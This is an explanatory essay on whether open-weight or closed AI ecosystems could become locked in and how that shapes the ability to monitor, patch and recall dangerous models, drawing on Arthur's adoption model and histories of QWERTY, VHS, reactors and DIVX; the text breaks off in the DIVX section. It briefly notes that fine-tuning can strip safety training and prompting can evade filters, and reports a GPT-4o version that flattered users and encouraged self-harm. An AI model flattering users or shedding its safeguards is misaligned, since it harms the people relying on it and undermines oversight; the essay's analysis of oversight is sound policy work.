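# Path dependence in open and proprietary AI ecosystems and the long-run capacity for oversight

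## What are open and closed AI ecosystems, and what does oversight require?

Companies that build large AI models release them in two main ways. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published models as files that anyone may download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their strongest models on servers that they or their partners control, and customers use the models by sending requests to those servers. People have built an ecosystem of tools, skills, products, firms and rules around each kind of model. Economists speak of path dependence when early events, some of them small or accidental, keep shaping an outcome long afterwards. If one kind of ecosystem gains an early lead that becomes hard to undo, that lead might also determine how well anyone can later monitor dangerous models, fix them or take them out of use.

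The files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can, in principle, run and alter the model. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory at its original precision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the chips at $300,000 or more. Many users therefore rent machines from a cloud company or pay a firm to run the model for them.

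Developers and users can also change the weights by training the model a little further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. Further training of this general kind can greatly increase a model's capabilities. According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and Z.ai admits that the cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the Beijing group Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo a model's safety training, and even harmless examples can weaken it by accident.

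A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training, compressing or merging a published one. In early September 2026, days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, the hosting site Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. A model's deployers are the people and organisations that build it into a product or run it for their own use. A deployer may well be using a derivative of a derivative without knowing who made the intermediate model.

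Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the weights of a closed model stay with the developer or its hosting partners, and users reach the model only as a service. Customers can still alter some closed models, because some developers let them fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and customers have sometimes overridden a model's safeguards this way.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

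Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has a stricter definition for AI. That definition, quoted by Foster (2025) in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. Most downloadable models don't meet the requirement on study because their developers withhold the training data and often the training code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch.

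GLM-5.3 also falls short on use. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that Z.ai did not choose the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost everything. The licence it chose requires a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, as IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Critics refer to the looser use of the word "open" as "open washing".

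The missing training data makes oversight harder because outsiders who cannot see what a model learned from are less able to predict what it can do. The licence terms probably matter less. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, even though Meta's licence forbade it.

### The forms in between

Several forms of release fall between a model that only a few testers can use and one that anyone can download. The table lists the options from most closed to most open.

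| Form of release | Where the weights are | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for a few | Developer's servers | Pick the users, watch use, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted access for all | Developer's or partners' servers | Watch use, block accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Developer's or partners' servers | The same, though users can now reshape the model's behaviour |
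| Gated download | Approved users' machines | Pick who gets a copy |
| Open weights run by a cloud firm | The firm's servers, and anywhere else | Ask the firm to watch or fix its own service |
| Open weights run by the user | Users' machines | Publish a better version |

Most of the order comes from Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how the American open-weight developer plans to widen access to its models. The company adds that in hosted fine-tuning the provider can still monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. The big change comes at the next level down, the gated download. Gating keeps out people the developer would not approve, but once an approved user has the file, the developer depends on that user's promises and security.

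Moving down the table in steps, and pausing to see what happens, is called staged release. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The practice then stayed rare among open-weight developers, or at least they seldom wrote about it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models, including the ten most downloaded language models of 2025, and found no mention of staged deployment. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the 16.

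The same company handled GLM-5.3 differently. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider hosted access followed, and the company released the weights on 28 August. Two weeks gives defenders little time to patch vulnerabilities, but the case shows that an open-weight developer can choose to stage a release.

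### One dangerous capability, three kinds of release

Oversight here means monitoring, patching and recall. Monitoring is observing what a model can do and how people are using it. Patching is removing a flaw or dangerous capability from the copies in use by changing the model or its safeguards. Recall is ending the use of a model that has already been released. Oversight capacity is the ability of developers, governments and outsiders to do these things when they need to.

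In a hypothetical case, a university group discovers five months after a model's release that the model can write working attacks on the controllers that dose chlorine at water treatment plants.

Suppose first that the model is closed. The group had only the model's answers to go on, so the discovery may have come late. Once the developer hears of it, though, it can search its records for similar requests, find the accounts behind them and block them, although Tse and colleagues observe that providers still see little of what their customers do downstream. The developer can also add a filter the same day and deploy a retrained model some weeks later. Both reach every user automatically, though clever prompting may still get round the filter. If all else fails, the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic temporarily did with models of its own in 2026, but then the waterworks engineers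 who were using the model to test their own defences lose it too. Casper and colleagues give a milder example from April 2025, when OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. All these measures depend on a developer willing to act or a government able to make it act.

Suppose instead that the developer published the weights. The university group can now look inside the model, fine-tune it to see how bad the worst case is, and give the finding to any other laboratory to check. But nobody can see who else has noticed the problem. The developer knows how often people downloaded the file but very little about what they did with it. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, but concede that these do not close this gap in knowledge. The developer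 can publish a corrected version, but each deployer has to decide to install it, and whoever made each of those 37 compressed copies would have to make it again. An attacker can keep using the old file. Hugging Face can take down the model's page, which makes the model harder to get but does not remove the copies people already have. There may be many such copies, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The engineers also keep their tool, since no company can take it from them.

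A cloud firm that runs an open-weight model for paying customers has nearly as much control over their use as a closed developer would. It can keep records, filter content, replace the model, and cut customers off. But an attacker who loses an account can move to another host or rent servers to run the model themselves. Oversight capacity in an open-weight ecosystem therefore depends a good deal on how much use passes through hosts that cooperate, and the users outside their reach are likely to include the ones an overseer most wants to find.

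### A claim with three links

The worry about path dependence can now be put exactly. It is a chain:

1. Early choices by developers, deployers and governments tilt adoption towards open-weight or towards closed models.
2. The tilt becomes hard to undo. Economists call the end state lock-in: leaving the established option costs more than most adopters will pay, even if another would serve them better.
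3. The kind of ecosystem that wins fixes what overseers can later do by way of monitoring, patching and recall.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Adoption might depend only on current price and quality, regardless of which ecosystem came first. An early tilt toward one ecosystem might be real but easy to reverse, if a deployer can change models in an afternoon. Or lock-in might be complete but matter little for oversight, because hosts supply the controls that open models lack, or because closed developers have controls and do not use them. Someone who gives the first link a 70% chance, and each of the next two 70% if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 34%.

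Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is true of every release, whatever happens to the market, so it does not show that an ecosystem is locked in. Deployers could all move to closed models next year, and increasingly outdated copies of open models would still be on people's disks. Conversely, a single open release of a dangerous enough model would defeat recall even if nearly everybody used closed models. The third link in the chain is therefore partly about individual releases and only partly about whether open or closed models dominate the market.

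The chain has to be pieced together from writers who each argue for part of it. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues for the first two links in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He lists the choice between open-weight and proprietary platforms among the early decisions that will carry over into later AI systems. He uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces. The term is broad enough to cover release decisions, though the examples he ties to it most closely are training data, alignment procedures and national content rules. He argues from historical analogy and presents no measurements. He also expects social conflict to make AI's course branch and even reverse, which is hard to reconcile with permanent lock-in.

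The third link resembles Tse and colleagues' claim that open release moves the capacity for oversight from the developer to everyone downstream. Thinking Machines describes the opposite effect, warning that without strong open models, expertise may gather in a few laboratories and leave everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells services built on open models, but its point is fair. Lock-in to closed models could also damage oversight by leaving outsiders dependent on whatever a few firms choose to show them.

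### Is "open versus closed" the right question?

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that the open–closed binary is false and comes from treating AI like software. Open-source software had one component that mattered, the source code, and a licence could settle whether it was open. An AI system has eight by their count: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model), operational records and controls, applications, and human labour. Each can be more or less open, and different companies control different ones. They add that the binary makes prohibition look like a natural option. California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required safety assurances that the developer of an open-weight frontier model could not give.

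If they are right, the first two links are somewhat doubtful, because "which ecosystem wins" may have no single answer. A bank can run open weights on a proprietary cloud, behind a closed filter, on chips from one dominant supplier. It might be locked in to the cloud or the chips but free to change the model. Nobel and colleagues still consider early decisions important, writing that how we govern openness today "will shape the future of AI".

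The objection has less force against the third link, though its strength depends on the oversight task. It is strong for monitoring, because a closed developer that opened its operational records to auditors might give them a better view of how people use a model than a developer who publishes only the weights. It is mixed for patching, since a host can fix its own service whatever the licence says. It is weak for recall, where the binary is nearly right because either someone beyond the developer's control has a working copy or no one does. If someone does, opening or closing the other seven components will not bring that copy back.

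## How can an early lead become permanent?

An early lead can last if leading makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Learning is one cause, because engineers find and fix the faults of whatever people use most. Network effects are another, because each adopter gains when others adopt the same thing, for instance through a wider choice of tools and trained staff. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

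### Arthur's adoption model

In Arthur's model, two technologies compete to replace an obsolete one. Neither has an owner who could cut its price or promote it. Adopters choose one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and keep their choice permanently. Half of them prefer one technology and half prefer the other. If the two technologies are open-weight and closed models, half of the deployers would rather run a model themselves and half would rather leave that to the developer.

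The payoff from a technology has a fixed part, which depends on the adopter's taste, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters. Each newcomer chooses whichever of the two technologies has the larger payoff at that time. Nobody can wait, and later adoptions do not change the payoffs of those who have already chosen.

An outside observer knows all of this except the order in which the two types arrive, and considers each type equally likely to arrive next. Arthur's "small events" are whatever determines that order, such as one firm's old machine breaking down a month before its neighbour's.

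At first, each adopter chooses the technology they prefer, so the gap between the two technologies grows or shrinks by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even adopters who prefer the other choose the leader, because the advantage of its larger user base outweighs their preference. From then on, every new adopter widens the gap.

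### A worked example

Suppose that a deployer's taste is worth 9.5 and that each earlier adopter adds 1.

| Deployer | Payoff from an open-weight model | Payoff from a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers open | 9.5 + number of earlier open adopters | Number of earlier closed adopters |
| Prefers closed | Number of earlier open adopters | 9.5 + number of earlier closed adopters |

Suppose 24 deployers have chosen open models and 15 have chosen closed ones, so open models lead by 9. The next deployer prefers closed models and would get a payoff of 24.5 from a closed model and 24 from an open one, so it chooses closed. If only 14 had chosen closed models, the closed payoff would be 23.5 and the same deployer would choose open. Once the lead reaches 10, deployers choose open models even if they prefer closed ones, so the lead keeps growing.

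How likely is each side to win? Write *d* for the lead of open models (negative if closed models are ahead) and *p(d)* for the chance that open models reach a lead of 10 first. The next arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so

*p(d)* = ½ *p(d + 1)* + ½ *p(d − 1)*.

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line. The line runs from 0 at *d* = −10, where closed models have won, to 1 at *d* = 10. This gives *p(d)* = (*d* + 10) / 20. Open models therefore have a 50% chance of winning from an even start, and a 15/20, or 75%, chance from a lead of 5.

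The expected number of further adoptions before the market tips, *T(d)*, follows in the same way. Each arrival uses up one adoption and then leaves the market one step higher or lower:

*T(d)* = 1 + ½ *T(d + 1)* + ½ *T(d − 1)*, with *T* = 0 at both ends.

The solution is *T(d)* = 100 − *d*², so the contest takes 100 adoptions on average from an even start and 75 from a lead of 5. About half of the contests that start even end within 76 adoptions, but a few long ones raise the average.

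A government that wants a particular result does best to act early. Before the market tips, persuading one deployer to choose a closed model instead of an open one changes the lead by two and the odds by ten percentage points. Afterwards, the same effort has almost no effect. If open models tip the market at 24 to 14 and another 100 deployers follow, the count becomes 124 to 14. A deployer who prefers closed models then gets a payoff of 124 from an open model and 23.5 from a closed one, so only a subsidy of more than 100.5 would change that choice. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while one large enough to work may drive out the other technology instead.

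A technology is also more likely to win if the deployers who prefer it are more loyal. If those who prefer closed models switch only once open models lead by 20, while those who prefer open models still switch once closed models lead by 10, closed models win two times in three. None of this requires either technology to be better.

### What removes the result

Lock-in depends on returns that keep rising with adoption. If earlier adopters add nothing to the payoff, each type of adopter always buys the technology it prefers, and the market approaches an even split. The lead still fluctuates, but it shrinks as a share of the total. After 10,000 adoptions, a typical lead is about 100 adoptions, or 1% of the market. If popularity makes a technology worse, as when hydroelectric builders use up the best dam sites, adopters switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two again share the market.

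Returns that rise for a while and then level off can also let both technologies survive, as Arthur notes, though this depends on where they level off. In the example, if only the first eight adopters of each technology add anything, the leader's advantage never exceeds 8, which is too little to outweigh a taste worth 9.5. If the first 50 count, the market will probably tip before both technologies reach the ceiling, but the subsidy needed to overcome the lock-in will stop growing once the leader reaches it. With open models at their ceiling of 50 and closed models stuck at 14, a deployer who prefers closed models needs a subsidy of just over 26.5 to choose them, however many others adopt open models afterward.

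A converter weakens the effect by letting users of one technology benefit from the other's user base, which makes a lead less valuable. If the converter passes on half of the benefit, tipping takes a lead of 20 and an average of 400 adoptions, the square of that lead. If it passes on nine-tenths, the lead needed rises to 96 and the average time to more than 9,000 adoptions. Only a perfect converter prevents tipping. For AI models, a converter might be software that sends the same request to either kind of model and returns the answer in the same format.

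A much better newcomer can win adopters even after the market has tipped. Against open models with 124 adopters, a new technology with no users must have a fixed payoff above 124 to attract deployers who prefer closed models, and above 133.5 to attract everyone at once. Both thresholds rise with each further adoption of open models unless returns level off. Arthur's model ties existing users to their first choice, but in practice they may also switch if the gain over the years ahead exceeds what they must spend or give up to do so.

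Adopters who look ahead make the largest difference, and economists disagree most about them. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reproduces a second example from Arthur, in which all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to each of its first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 with every ten adopters. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone after. A hundred adopters of A gain 1,450 in total, whereas a hundred adopters of B would have gained 1,750.

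The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that somebody could profit from preventing this mistake. Suppose a company owns B and nobody is promoting A. The company could win the first ten adopters by paying them just over 6 each and the next ten by paying just over 3 each, about 90 in all. The ten after that need only a token payment. From the thirty-first adopter on, B is worth more than an untried A, and the company could charge adopters for the difference, collecting up to 840 in total by the hundredth. Patents and other forms of ownership can therefore prevent lock-in to a worse technology.

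This remedy requires someone to know the payoffs in advance, or to guess them well enough to risk money. Arthur also found that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. If later adoptions affect an adopter's payoff, a deployer who prefers closed models but sees open ones five ahead, with a 75% chance of winning, may adopt an open one at once. The market then tips well before the lead reaches 10.

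### David's account of path dependence

The economic historian Paul David put forward the more general idea of path dependence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), with the standard typewriter keyboard as his example. He named three conditions that led to lock-in there:

- The parts of the system had to fit together, as typists' skills had to fit the machines.
- The system became cheaper per user as it spread.
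- People could not easily reverse what they had invested, in this case mainly their training.

The costs of conversion also decided who adapted. Manufacturers could rearrange keys more cheaply than typists could relearn them, so manufacturers gave way.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, formally defines a random process as path dependent if its own history changes the probabilities of its long-run outcomes. The worked example meets this definition because the chance that open models take the whole market rises from 50% at the start to 75% once they are five ahead and 100% once they are ten ahead. With constant returns, by contrast, the long-run split is even whatever happens early on. David uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a state it will not leave without an outside shock, such as a new invention or a change in the law.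 That state may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets.

*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) later set out what a historian must show to establish path dependence. First, there must have been several possible paths, each stable enough that people on it would not soon drift back to a common result. Second, whoever or whatever selected the path must have done so for reasons unconnected with the consequences that now matter. The people involved may still have acted rationally. A company that publishes a model's weights to win customers from a rival, without considering whether anyone could later recall the model, would fit this description.

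### Three degrees of path dependence

If an early accident led nearly all deployers to settle on open-weight models, would that path dependence mean the market had made a mistake? Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers on path dependence treat three different claims as one.

In first-degree path dependence, an early accident has lasting effects but does no harm. If open models took the lead this way, closed models would have served deployers no better, so nobody would have reason to regret the outcome.

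In second-degree path dependence, a choice that was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time turns out badly. For example, researchers might discover ten years later that closed models would have been far cheaper to secure, and deployers might then regret choosing open ones.

Third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. Deployers did not adopt closed models, even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that these were the better choice, and a workable arrangement would have brought deployers to them at a cost below the benefit. The term also covers cases where the benefits of switching now would exceed the cost, but nobody switches.

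Only third-degree path dependence shows a market failure, because only there did the market pass up a feasible improvement. In the first degree there was nothing to improve, and in the second a government with the same information would have chosen no better. Liebowitz and Margolis count the costs of changing course as real costs, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. Suppose 1,000 deployers would each gain 10 by switching and retraining costs each of them 6, which leaves a surplus of 4,000. If organising the move costs 5,000, they are right to stay. If it costs 1,000 and they still don't move, that is third-degree path dependence, and whoever arranged the switch could earn up to 3,000. Because people look for such profits, Liebowitz and Margolis expect these cases to be rare, and in 1995 they said that nobody had convincingly documented one.

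### How defenders of path dependence reply

David replies that third-degree path dependence is rare because of how it is defined. If everyone would be better off leaving, even after paying every cost of doing so, including the cost of bargaining, rational people would already have left. The rarity of such cases is therefore little evidence of how much harm path dependence does. The objection is fair for errors that persist today, but less so for errors that people could have avoided in the past, which Liebowitz and Margolis also count as third-degree.

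David also argues that economists should add up the costs of an early choice along the whole path instead of taking today's position as given. In the example with 1,000 deployers, staying put is efficient when organising the move costs 5,000, but each deployer still misses out on a benefit of 10 that it might have had for very little if the first few had chosen differently. People also spend money patching and working around an old choice, and they tend to record that spending as progress. David's example is the repair of software that stored years as two digits, which he expected to cost about $300 billion.

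Puffert points out that the cases defenders cite usually involve poor foresight, so they belong to the second degree, but he still considers them important. They also matter for policy because, if nobody yet knows which technology is better, a government can try to delay an irreversible commitment and pay for better information. David recommends this over picking winners, while accepting that delay has drawbacks. Puffert adds that path dependence determines who wins and loses, even where the total gain is the same either way.

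The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that anyone who alleges a market failure should identify a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs. David answers that once a researcher has shown that adopters affect one another's payoffs outside the price system, economic theory gives no reason to presume an efficient result, so anyone who claims the result was efficient should have to show it. Both standards are hard to meet because they require estimating what would have happened otherwise.

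The argument about profit seems weakest for AI oversight where the people harmed are not adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis define efficiency by the total benefit to society, so harm to outsiders counts in principle. But their remedy relies on people who gain from a better choice and are willing to pay for it. An attacker might use a model that cannot be recalled to disrupt a town's water supply. The residents were never customers in the market for models, and no supplier could easily have charged them for their share of the benefit from a better choice. A lock-in that suits every deployer could therefore still be bad for oversight.

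### Telling lock-in from a better product

A technology may also dominate for years because it is better or cheaper, so a long lead is poor evidence of lock-in. When a later entrant overtakes the leader, that is better evidence against lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis emphasize that the VHS video format, which had a longer playing time, overtook Betamax after starting about two years behind.

The basic difficulty, according to Castaldi and Dosi's *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, is that researchers generally observe only one of the many histories that could have followed from the same beginning. They therefore have to look for situations where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

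| Situation | If the leader is locked in | If the leader is simply better |
|---|---|---|
| Separate markets had different early leaders | Each market keeps its own early leader | The same technology wins in all of them |
| An accident shifts early adoption but leaves quality and price alone | The shift lasts after the accident is over | Shares return to where they were heading |
| A converter makes the two compatible | New adopters go back to their own tastes | The leader keeps its share |
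| Some adopters gain nothing from other users | They choose the rival more often than others do | They choose the leader as often as others do |
| The rival becomes clearly better for an adopter starting afresh | Most new adopters still choose the leader | New adopters move to the rival |

Comparing separate markets is the closest thing to rerunning history. In the worked example, if five isolated markets each start even, the chance that the same technology wins in all of them is one in sixteen. Five identical results would suggest a cause other than luck. But this comparison works only if the markets are separate, and they rarely are when anyone can download a model from anywhere.

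Accidental shifts in adoption are a more promising test for lock-in in AI than correlations between a model's popularity and its later growth, since good models attract users with or without network effects. A researcher needs an event that moved users for reasons unrelated to the models' quality, such as a long outage at one developer or a legal dispute that delayed a release, followed by a period in which the rivals were about equally good. If the users who left came back within months, the lead that rivals gained was easy to reverse. If they stayed away and newcomers followed them, that would be evidence of lock-in. To show third-degree path dependence as well, the researcher would need records of what deployers and governments knew when they chose, and of an alternative they could have arranged at the time.

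## What happened in past contests between standards?

Economists have looked for evidence of lock-in from the histories of keyboards, video recorders and nuclear reactors, from sales data and from laboratory experiments. They have mostly argued over whether early leaders stayed ahead and whether the winning technologies were worse than their rivals.

### Was the QWERTY keyboard really worse?

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout around 1870 while trying to stop his typewriter from jamming. The gunmaker Remington finished the layout in 1873. By David's account its early lead was tiny, since Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines that could not jam in the same way soon appeared. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.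 But the developers of touch typing built it around Remington's layout in the late 1880s, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

The claim that QWERTY's dominance did harm depends on whether the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 was better. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that is right, employers ignored an easy profit for decades.

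Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Dvorak was a naval officer during the war, which gives some reason to doubt the Navy's result in favor of his keyboard. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, ten typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed.

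Employers' behavior also casts doubt on the Navy's figure. David argues that a firm has little reason to pay for a skill that typists can take to another job. That would hardly deter a firm if it could recover the cost in ten days rather than two years. Computer users can now switch layouts without changing the hardware, but very few do. Even people learning to type for the first time nearly always learn QWERTY. This suggests that the layout is locked in but that the loss from using it is small, because a learner who expected to type 30% faster for life would have a good reason to choose another layout.

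Historians still disagree about how the QWERTY layout arose. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) tests several stories about its origins using probability theory and simple electronic searches, and finds strong support for David's arguments. But *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) says that David's article left many people with two important misconceptions. Although QWERTY is good evidence that a slight lead can last for more than a century, it is weak evidence that such a lead does harm.

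### How VHS overtook Betamax

Sony launched its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the contest through production figures, trade reports and the companies' records.

| Year | Betamax machines made | VHS machines made | Betamax share that year | Betamax share of all made so far |
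|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% | 64% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% | 58% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% | 48% |
| 1980 | 1.5 million | 2.9 million | 34% | 39% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 23.5 million | 20% | 26% |
| 1986 | 1.1 million | 29.6 million | 4% | 16% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 44.8 million | 0.3% | 11% |

Of the Betamax and VHS recorders made by the end of 1977, 58% were Betamax. In Arthur's adoption model, a lead like that improves the leader's odds, but Betamax lost its lead within a year. One reason is that the lead was small compared with the market to come. Manufacturers had made about 1.1 million recorders by the end of 1977, less than half of 1% of the 240 million they would make by the end of 1988.

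Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, both formats also had owners who could promote them. Sony wanted partners but would not build machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused, saying the machine was not yet ready. JVC supplied Hitachi instead, then Sharp, Mitsubishi and most of the large European brands. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, built factories ahead of demand, so by 1978 the VHS makers could produce 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group.

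Playing time mattered too. The first Betamax recorded for one hour. The American company RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and decided that no recorder with a playing time under two hours would sell. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and doubled the playing time to four hours in two months. Sony did not exceed four hours until March 1979.

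In 1977, a buyer who wanted a whole film or match on one tape had good reason to choose VHS over Sony's Betamax, even though people often describe VHS as the worse product. Cusumano and colleagues found the two formats close in price and features, but Sony usually introduced new features first. They also thought Betamax might have had the better picture.

Network effects affected the contest between VHS and Betamax later than popular accounts imply. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes, so the supply of films cannot explain why VHS pulled ahead in 1978. Sales and rentals of films on tape doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked the format that most customers owned, and Betamax's share of production fell from 20% to 8% in one year. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won anyway, but that Betamax might have survived as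 a second format without the rental boom. Increasing returns seem to have eliminated Betamax only after alliances and manufacturing had decided the contest.

Hiroshi Ohashi's 2003 study of the American VCR market from 1978 to 1986 found that buyers valued a format more when it had more users. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated how the same market might have developed under other conditions and found no irreversible critical mass, which is a number of users beyond which a format is bound to win. The findings are compatible because a larger user base can help the leader without guaranteeing that it stays ahead.

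### When governments choose

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate, according to *Pressuring light water* in Nuclear Engineering International. Like Robin Cowan's 1990 history of the industry, the article attributes the choice of light water largely to factors outside the technology. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and American manufacturers applied the experience they gained from its programme to power stations. The US government then supported light water at home and abroad.

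This fits David's requirement that people choose a path for reasons unconnected with the consequences that matter later, since a power station's reactor does not need to be small enough for a submarine. It is much harder to say whether another design would have been better, because engineers have spent decades fixing the faults of light-water reactors, while the alternatives got far less money and running time. Comparing the designs today therefore favours the one that received early support. The same problem arises wherever a technology improves with use.

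Governments had less success with computer networks. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization developed OSI, a set of rules for exchanging data, and several governments backed it. From 1990 the United States required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought network equipment. Its rival, TCP/IP, was already in use and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Agencies kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. TCP/IP's early lead may have protected it, but its low cost and availability would also have done so.

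A later episode within the same family of rules looks more like costly lock-in. Engineers knew by the early 1990s that version 4 of the Internet Protocol, which gives each connected device its address, would run out of addresses. They published a replacement, version 6, in the mid-1990s, but about thirty years later much of the internet still depends on version 4. A network operator gains little by moving before others do, and many devices can share one address in the meantime. Nobody disputes the shortage, but Liebowitz and Margolis would still ask whether a faster move would have been worth its cost, and the answer may be no.

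### What happens across many markets, and in the laboratory

Markets with network effects do not always settle on one standard. In 1997 American companies sold two incompatible kinds of 56K modem, a device for faster internet access over telephone lines. To get the higher speed, a household needed the same kind as its internet provider. In a 2006 study, Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman found that providers were less likely to choose a kind of modem if more of their local competitors had chosen it. Choosing the other kind probably reduced the competition a provider faced for the same customers. The market remained split until the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, issued a common standard in 1998.

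Inexpensive converters can also allow several standards to survive. *Winners take some* (2013) gives the example of flash memory cards. A card has to fit the device, as a video cassette does, but inexpensive adapters let people move files between formats, and no single format had taken over. Arthur's model predicts this outcome when a converter gives each standard's users most of the benefit of the other standard's users.

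Case histories usually cover one contest each, but Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj compared 19 categories of computer products and services in a 2009 study, using magazine reviews to measure quality. They found that market leadership changed often, usually after a different product became the best, and that network effects tended to strengthen the advantage of good products. This is probably the best evidence that quality usually wins. However, reviewers may rate a product highly partly because it is popular. Many of the contests were also between brands that ran on the same type of computer, so a customer could switch word processors without leaving the larger standard, the computer itself.

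Also in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published a laboratory test of the QWERTY story. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two platforms and earned more when others chose the same one. No group got stuck on the worse platform, even when that platform had a head start. They concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes this line with approval.

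The experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. The volunteers were in small groups, could see what each platform paid and could switch in the next round at no cost. Typists had to retrain to switch keyboards, and owners of a video recorder had to buy another one to switch formats. The experiment does show that a head start alone is not enough, so where lock-in does occur, switching costs and the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people are the more likely causes.

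### DIVX, a disc that needed the seller's permission

The contest between DVD and DIVX resembles the choice between open-weight and closed models more closely than the others, because the seller of DIVX kept control of it after the sale. A group of electronics makers and film studios launched DVD in the United States in early 1997, after agreeing on a single standard to avoid another format war. That September, the electronics chain Circuit City announced DIVX, a variation on DVD that it would develop with a Los Angeles law firm.

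A customer could buy a DIVX disc for about $5 and watch it as often as they liked for 48 hours after first pressing play. After that the disc locked. The player had a modem that connected to the company's computers, and the customer could pay for another viewing or, for some films, pay more to unlock the disc for good. DIVX players could also play DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs.

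DVDs carried copy protection, and a region code tied each disc to players sold in one part of the world. But the owner of a DVD could play it at any time without anyone's permission.

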